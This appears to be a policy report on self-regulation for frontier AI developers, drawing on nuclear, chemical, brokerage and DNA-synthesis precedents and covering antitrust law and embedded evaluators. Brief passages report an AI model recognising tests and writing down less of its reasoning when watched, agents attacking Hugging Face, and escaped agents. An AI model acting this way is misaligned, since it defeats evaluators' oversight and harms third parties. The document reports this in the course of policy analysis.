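The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar plants outside the programme, nobody can tell whether Responsible Care contributed to the reduction.

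The programme did repair its members' shared reputation, though without measurably reducing their pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A regulator should therefore judge an AI safety body by what its members do, since public confidence in the industry may recover even if their conduct does not improve.

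### Brokers that must belong

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form such associations, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. A firm that leaves or is expelled therefore loses most of its business, whereas an expelled chemical company could carry on as before.

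FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers and inspects firms. It can fine, suspend or expel them. In recent years it has usually expelled fewer than ten firms and barred a few hundred individuals a year. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's 2020 revenue.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve almost all of FINRA's rule changes after a public comment period. Brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members fund FINRA, but its board must include more people from outside the industry than from within it. The SEC gets thousands of inspections without having to hire the inspectors, and it can still overrule FINRA.

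Critics doubt that FINRA uses these powers well. It and its predecessor failed to stop Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme while his brokerage firm was a member. FINRA replied that the fraud took place in his investment advice business, which it did not regulate. That defence is partly fair, but it shows that a firm can move misconduct to where its inspectors have no authority.

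The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. Some firms specialised in hiring past offenders. The records are public, so lack of information can't be the whole problem. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that hires managers whom another company dismissed for skipping tests.

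In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that letting a private organisation close a firm without government review was probably unconstitutional. A private American body with the power to shut down an AI developer would face the same objection.

### Two codes for made-to-order DNA

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could misuse this service to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus. The companies can compare each order with the known genes of dangerous organisms and ask suspicious customers to explain themselves. In 2009 the companies disagreed about how to do this.

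The International Association Synthetic Biology, a mostly German group, wanted companies to compare orders with large public gene databases and have an expert examine any worrying match. Two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list of dangerous genes. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed any dangerous gene not on the list.

The German-led group adopted its code in early November 2009. About two weeks later, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other suppliers published a rival code as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Like the German-led code, it required a search of the large databases and a human review of suspicious orders, so neither code included the cheaper method. No government made the companies agree. *Nature* had reported the dispute that summer, and presumably neither group wanted its customers to see it as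 the careless one. The US government was also drafting voluntary guidance, which it issued in 2010.

This is an encouraging case, because competition led to the stricter method. But human review was inexpensive compared with losing a large customer's trust, whereas stricter AI testing could take a developer months. The consortium's founders also made about 80% of the world's synthetic genes, by their own estimate. Even that share gives limited protection, because a criminal needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and the same is true of badly guarded AI models.

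Even DNA suppliers that screen their orders can miss a disguised one. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. By then the US government had decided to require federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, which would give other suppliers a commercial reason to start screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy.

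### What separated success from failure

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA | DNA synthesis codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong after Bhopal | Moderate, since clients can change brokers | Strong if a serious misuse occurred |
| Number of firms | About 55 at first, fewer after mergers | 130 in 1990, 160 in 1996 | About 3,200 | Five founders of the larger group, several dozen members later |
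| Compulsory membership | In practice, through insurance | Only for members of the trade association | By law | No |
| Inspection | Teams of peers | Self-grading, then outside certifiers from 2005 | FINRA's own inspectors | Mostly left to each supplier |
| Sanction | Poor ratings, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, which it hardly used | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of membership |
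| Public regulator | The NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforce pollution law but not the codes | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Voluntary US guidance |
| Result | Large safety gains, partly its own work | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents | Many penalties, but repeat offenders remain | A strict common method, with gaps |

The clearest contrast is between INPO and Responsible Care, which both followed a disaster and tried to protect a shared reputation. INPO's inspectors examined how crews ran a plant, and an operator that ignored them risked losing its insurance and licence. Chemical companies risked little by ignoring Responsible Care's codes, even after the programme introduced outside certification. FINRA's record shows that compulsory membership and heavy penalties are not enough if offenders can find another employer.

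Four cases are too few to establish which feature matters most. The table lists six features that might explain the results. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and these cases cover four. INPO had nearly every advantage, so it is unclear whether it would have succeeded without the insurer or the NRC. The results are also hard to compare, since one body tries to prevent meltdowns and another tries to prevent fraud. Only Responsible Care has a good comparison group. All four bodies lasted long enough for researchers to study them, so the sample leaves out any that collapsed early. The European car makers' agreement, another promise without duties for each company, failed in much the same way as Responsible Care, but it adds only one case.

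### Do AI developers share the damage?

Trout argues that AI developers are in the same position as nuclear operators. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan closed nearly all its reactors for years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. An AI disaster could likewise turn the public and governments against every developer, yet each is tempted to free-ride on the others' caution.

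He also argues that peer review would be useful even if all developers meant well, because they could still wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of making this mistake. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 33% with 20. Reviewers from other companies could catch some of these errors.

The events of 2026 only partly support the comparison. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, no government stopped Google or Meta from training models. In November, the European Commission sent its follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. So most of the official pressure fell on individual developers.

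Customers can also switch AI developers within days, while households near Three Mile Island could not choose a safer reactor. In the earlier example, B lost 2 when A made a careless release. If B also won customers worth 1.5 from A after an accident, it would lose only 0.5 overall and have little reason to pay for inspections of A. An accident that killed many people would probably be different, because governments might restrict the whole industry. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing catastrophes, but perhaps not in preventing the smaller incidents that could warn of them.

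Competition would also make peer inspection harder for AI developers. King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced competition among nuclear operators, which made it easier for them to lend each other engineers and discuss their mistakes. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic for two weeks might learn how it trains its models, so AI developers would probably need inspectors who work for none of them. They could still copy INPO's private meeting of chief executives and present ratings there of, for example, how quickly each company notices an escaped agent.

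The chemical studies suggest that an industry safety body without penalties might do well at keeping agents contained and badly at preventing misuse. Containment resembles preventing explosions, because the developer suffers from its own failure and can use advice from others. Preventing misuse is more like pollution control, since most of the harm falls on strangers. A regulator should therefore save its legal powers for misuse.

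A regulator should also collect the same figures from members and non-members from the start. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required all chemical plants above a certain size to report their emissions. No such record exists for AI, but if every frontier developer had to report escapes, how long it took to notice them, and the results of a common misuse test, researchers could later find out whether the planned Standards Authority had changed anything.

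### A mutual insurer as the rule-maker

Trout proposes using insurance to give AI developers a body like INPO. The law would require the few developers at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the release of a biological weapon. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer that covers only its owner, because it would have no reason to be strict.

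Ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large and unfamiliar risks. The developers could then form a mutual, which would inspect them, set conditions for cover and pay for safety research. If they failed to agree, the government would make the insurance industry cover them jointly, at a higher price. Trout regards this as worse than a mutual, and its main use is to pressure the developers into forming one. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund his research.

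Since 1975, US law has required all nuclear operators to contribute after a very costly accident at any plant. Yet they created neither INPO nor a mutual insurer until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The blogger Devanney thinks the accident made them notice that they were insuring each other. This suggests that a duty to pay after a disaster may be too remote to change behaviour, and that a yearly premium is harder to ignore. But insurance alone did not prevent the accident, since an investor-owned insurer already covered the operators' liability to the public.

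Premiums would probably be too small to make an AI developer careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance per year of an accident that uses up its $2 billion of cover, and a careless one has a 2% chance. Fair premiums would be $20 million and $40 million. If the inspectors can tell the two apart, the careless one pays an extra $20 million a year. If they can't, and five members split the extra cost equally, it pays only $4 million of it. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $20 million in about nine hours, so it would pay that much to release a model a week earlier.

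The mutual's main power would be to refuse cover to a company that can't legally operate without it. This is close to a licensing power, but a legislature would first have to make insurance mandatory. American states regulate insurance, so California or New York could probably pass such a law without Congress.

Insurers would struggle to price the risk of AI catastrophes because no one has good data on them. Trout concedes this but argues that a government agency would face the same problem, and that insurers can set conditions as well as prices. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that protect their accounts with only a password. Trout's own review also found that insurers cope badly with dangers nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

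The members might also prefer low standards. When courts judge a company's care by what is usual in its industry, a mutual that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping the usual level of care low. Trout therefore wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals. Without that rule, the mutual might bring careless developers up to the average and discourage anyone from doing better.

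The mandate should also give any developer that loses its insurance cover a quick appeal to a public agency, as brokers can appeal to the SEC, because the developer's competitors would own the mutual.

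## What competition law allows developers to agree

Industry bodies, peer inspections and mutual insurers all require rival developers to agree on something, and such agreements attract scrutiny under competition law. Most joint safety work is probably lawful in the United States and Europe. The legal risk rises if an agreement limits what the companies sell or when they sell it.

### What American law forbids

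Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judge agreements in two ways.

Some agreements, mainly price fixing, dividing up customers and joint limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without asking about their effects or motives. Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

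If three developers agree on one way to measure whether a model can break into a computer network, they could argue that this helps competition by letting buyers compare models. If the same three agree to release nothing until spring, a court might refuse to consider their reasons.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, but that they might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from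 the developers.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. It can also bring civil cases, as can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. A private plaintiff who wins is owed three times its loss and can collect all of it from any one participant, who cannot make the others contribute. If a joint delay cost customers $100 million, they could demand $300 million from a start-up with 5% of sales. Small developers therefore have more reason than Google to fear a lawsuit.

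### What European law forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production and technical development. An agreement is still lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restriction and leaves real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. If they are wrong, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

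Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard normally raises no concern if anyone in the market can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everybody can use it on fair terms. Voluntary compliance is a problem for safety because the least careful developer can ignore the standard. A regulator can avoid this problem by letting the industry write the standard and making it compulsory by law.

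In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel cars. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their agreement to use a common filler neck for the tanks. AI developers could likewise agree on how to run a test, but an understanding that none of them will be safer than the law requires would probably be a cartel.

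### Six joint acts, from safer to riskier

The ratings below are judgements about US law. The details of an agreement could move it up or down.

| Joint act | Risk | Reason | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioning government | Very low | The Supreme Court protects joint requests for laws | A private deal to act as if the law had passed |
| Sharing test methods | Low | Each developer still decides what to sell | Keeping the methods from smaller rivals |
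| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Each company repairs its own product | Adding launch dates, or agreeing to refuse the same customer |
| Common thresholds for dangerous abilities | Low to moderate | A threshold only describes a model until somebody attaches a duty to it | Setting it so that only a rival's model crosses it |
| A common release condition | Moderate to high | A failed test keeps a product off the market | Letting competitors decide who has passed |
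| An agreed delay in training | High | A court may see a plain limit on output | No end date, or no specific danger |

The protection for petitioning dates from 1961, when the Court sided with railways that had campaigned for laws against competing trucking companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day delay before every release, even though agreeing on that delay among themselves could violate competition law.

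This difference matters for government testing. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that several companies might want to give the government longer but fear falling behind if they do so alone. If they agreed on 90 days, a plaintiff could call that a limit on output, but a statute requiring 90 days would remove the legal problem.

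An official's encouragement does not exempt an agreement from competition law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that tacit approval by government employees would not give them immunity. So the White House gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no legal protection when it told them to agree on standards among themselves.

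A joint pause carries the most legal risk, though how much depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should also stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares four versions of their scheme.

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
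- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause, the companies have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it breaks no competition rule.

A promise to notify rivals, a right to check on them and a penalty for cheating would make a pause effective. They would also make it easier to challenge in court, because each is evidence that the companies had an agreement.

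### How writing standards can lead to liability

Two Supreme Court cases show how a company can use a safety standard against a competitor. Both involved private codes that many American states or cities had adopted as law.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, faced a new rival, Hydrolevel, whose device waited briefly before cutting the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about such delays, and the chairman then drafted the answer. The society sent the answer on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

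In 1982 the Court held the society itself liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though its leaders had neither approved the plan nor gained from it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would run the same risk if it let engineers on loan from one developer interpret its tests for another developer's model.

In *Allied Tube* (1988), a pipe manufacturer, but not the standards body, was held liable for its part in packing a vote on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should permit plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. They broke none of the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes for wiring, argued that it had in effect been lobbying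 governments, which is exempt from antitrust liability, because so many of them adopt the code. The Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a commercial interest in the result. A jury had put the loss at $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

The steel makers might have won the vote lawfully by showing that plastic pipes were dangerous. An AI standards body should therefore record the technical reasons for each decision and prevent any group of companies from buying a majority.

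### The available protections and their gaps

| Protection | What developers gain | Who can still sue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and no triple damages if they notify the government | Anyone | In force |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | States and private plaintiffs, and the department if it changes its mind | Available |
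| Guidelines on collaboration among competitors | An idea of how federal enforcers would judge a plan | States and private plaintiffs | Withdrawn in December 2024, apparently with no replacement |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | A defence for sharing information and for joint delays | Anyone, but developers could use the defence | A bill, with no sign that it has passed |

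The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, testing and the exchange of research results. In the earlier example, it would reduce the damages from $300 million to $100 million. Felstead thinks it would probably cover jointly designed tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. It also requires a contract, so it wouldn't cover a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and calls a rival developer the next day without one.

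Since 2004 the act has also covered standards bodies that are open and balanced and offer an appeals process. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part. A well-designed standards body for AI could qualify, but its founders could still face triple damages for what they did there.

The Justice Department can use a business review letter to tell a company that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI developers have not asked for a letter because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation. The review often takes months. But in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer companies working on Covid-19 within seven days, and they could make the same promise for AI safety.

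The DOJ and FTC's 2000 collaboration guidelines included a "safety zone" for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that share together, so they would have gained more from another passage. In it, the agencies promised to weigh the effects of restrictions that a genuine collaboration reasonably needs, even if courts might otherwise treat those restrictions as automatically illegal.

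In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the Justice Department set a 24 April deadline for comments. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust experts whom the Chamber questioned in November were still asking for guidance on AI.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from US antitrust law when they warn each other about software attacks, but it does not cover warnings about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. MeriTalk reported that Congress had extended the Act only until 30 January 2026, so a convenor should confirm that it is still in force before relying on it.

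### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, and two members of the House introduced it there. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. A standard against discrimination or fraud would therefore get no protection.

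The bill would let companies share information about the listed risks. After notifying the Justice Department in writing, they could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their plan would probably increase the risks.

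People who drafted a forerunner of the bill write in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely under these conditions. But the bill's text has weaknesses. Companies would have to give notice but not wait for an answer, the public couldn't see the notice, and a delay could last indefinitely. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing and boycotts among the things that stay illegal, but the bill applies that list only to sharing information, not to joint delays. A delay meant to keep prices up would still fail the "exclusive purpose" test, though somebody would first have to find out about it and sue.

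The bill might also reassure companies less than its sponsors hope. Suppose three developers delay their models by two months because of a real danger, and one of them was already two months behind schedule. A plaintiff would argue that the late company wanted time to catch up, and a court might need years to decide.

Both chambers sent the bill to their judiciary committees. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* still listed it as introduced. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The annual defence bill may offer a faster route. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. A convenor should check whether the final version includes it.

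### The dispute over a waiver

Felstead wants narrow protections for safety work and opposes a general exemption for AI companies. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he proposes new guidelines, an exemption for sharing information, and a change to the research act that would permit a pause with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review. He mainly argues that legal uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would probably uphold.

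Amodei's request is also limited. For the parts of his pacing plan that need government support, a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said the three companies don't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today. The two positions are compatible, because developers can probably write common tests without a waiver, but agreeing to limit training would be a serious risk.

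Critics think an antitrust exemption for AI developers would lead to a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also suspicious of the request. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

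The money at stake makes this fear reasonable. Suppose three developers together sell $2 billion of AI services a month, and new models normally force them to cut prices by 20%. A joint three-month delay would postpone the cut and bring them about $1.2 billion in extra revenue, even if safety were their only motive. A waiver for delays should therefore require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger, and should end on a fixed date.

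Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or review letters from the agencies. One warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to any guidance that let officials trade competition against safety, because advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. For common tests and warnings, the experts are probably right. But guidance or a letter doesn't help with a joint pause, because only a statute can stop a private plaintiff from suing.

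### Real risk and convenient caution

Competition law allows a developer to take safety measures on its own, such as delaying its model, admitting outside evaluators or publishing its test results. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not taking these steps is making an excuse.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Their caution about identifying distillation seems excessive. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which accounts look fraudulent and OpenAI decides alone whether to block them, the exchange resembles the cybersecurity warnings that the antitrust agencies endorsed in 2014. Their caution about countering it is easier to defend, because an agreement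 to refuse the same customers could count as a boycott.

Companies may also limit cooperation for reasons other than competition law. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, but either company might have wanted to keep its unreleased work secret. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

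A regulator can ask a hesitant company to put its lawyers' objection in writing, then offer to raise it with the Justice Department. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If a company still won't describe a plan when it has the regulator's support, competition law is probably not its main concern.

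### Precautions for a convenor

A convenor can create an illegal agreement by accident. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had agreed with one another, although nobody proved that they had met.

1. Write down the scope before the first meeting. Name the danger, the test, the information each company will provide and the date when the work ends.
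2. Have a competition lawyer at every meeting, with the authority to stop it. Keep an agenda and minutes, and apply the same rules to dinners and group chats.
3. Allow no talk of prices, costs, customers, launch dates or training schedules. If a test requires such information, each company should send it to an independent evaluator, who tells the others only what they need for safety.
4. Invite safety researchers and keep sales and product managers away.
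5. Open membership to any developer that meets published criteria, with fees that a small company can afford. No one should interpret a standard in a case that involves a competitor of their employer.
6. Ask each company separately whether it will adopt the standard, and leave it free to do more. Signatures that take effect only when enough rivals have signed are useful for a common test, but they would be damaging evidence in a case about a delay.
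7. Take any joint delay to the legislature or the Justice Department before the companies discuss its terms. A public promise to slow down if others do, such as Anthropic's, also needs a lawyer's review, because a court might read it as an offer.
8. Publish the standard, the reasons for it and the results, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. Smaller developers and customers can then see whether the group is reducing a danger or protecting its members' sales.

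## Checking compliance and reaching developers that stay out

A lawful agreement can still fail if a member secretly breaks it or a capable developer never joins. Either possibility gives careful members a reason to stop being careful. A negotiator therefore has to show each developer what the others are doing and find effective ways to pressure companies that haven't signed.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

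A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others act, such as "we will slow down if other developers verifiably slow down". It protects a developer from being the only careful one, because it requires nothing until others act. But if every developer makes this promise, they can all end up waiting for someone else to slow down first.

Even an honest developer may fail to act on such a promise. Suppose developer A prefers a shared slow-down, getting 5 if both it and developer B slow down, 4 if only B does, 1 if neither does, and −1 if only A does. If A thinks the chance that B has slowed down is *p*, it expects 5*p* − (1 − *p*) from slowing down and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from carrying on. Slowing down is better for A only if *p* is above two thirds.

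Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B has slowed down, and an evaluator inside B then reports that it has. If the evaluator would miss one secret training run in ten, A can be 91% sure that B has slowed down, and A slows down too. If the evaluator would miss six in ten, A can be only 63% sure and does not slow down, so a weak inspection can have no more effect than no inspection.

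Two leading developers have also written conditions that let them do less. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. (The framework says OpenAI would announce such a change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.)

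Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. But if the leading US companies are as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic may never have a large enough lead to meet its own condition for pausing.

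Conditions that let a developer relax its safety measures are easier to trigger than conditions that require it to strengthen them, because a rival's release of a model without safeguards is public, whereas hardly anyone can see that a rival has postponed a training run.

*Coordinated Pausing*, the joint-pause scheme by Alaga and Schuett, avoids part of this problem by tying the pause to a failed test. An evaluator can confirm a failed test more easily than a general slow-down, provided that the developer ran the test properly and reported the result. In the version that relies on public pressure alone, nobody has the power to make developers do either.

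### What evaluators inside a company can see

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period and sees much of what its employees see. Amodei wants such evaluators to check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

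Tests of a finished model are becoming less informative, which strengthens the case for this kind of access. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An evaluator with access to training data and records of the model's internal use has evidence beyond these tests.

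Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun this work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Company computers, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI; no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work |
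| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
| Staff | May talk to the team as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves whom the team may question |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories set in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

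The details about METR come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds its architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for competitors. It also reports that the six evaluators cannot share what they learn, even with METR colleagues.

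METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can read relevant code, training data and intermediate model versions. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

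METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. This reply is reasonable for a pilot, but as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and a negotiator needs that check most. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an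 "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

### Who pays, who reads the report and what gets cut

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says donations fund METR. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so no single developer could ruin it by withdrawing a fee. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers too. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be given access again. A regulator could reduce that risk by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning one to each developer for a fixed term,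 and paying them through a levy on all developers.

Who evaluators report to matters as much as how they are funded. A bank examiner reports to a public supervisor, who can act on facts the bank wants to keep secret. If an AI evaluator can only publish its findings, no supervisor sees the parts the company removes. Evaluators should therefore send the full report to a government body and to an independent committee of the company's board, and publish the redacted version at the same time.

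METR's report of 5 November shows how much redactions can hide. The work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it. METR studied about eleven weeks of internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

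The report was still useful because it let an outsider reach a conclusion that a company might put off announcing about itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the report with Anthropic's own policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

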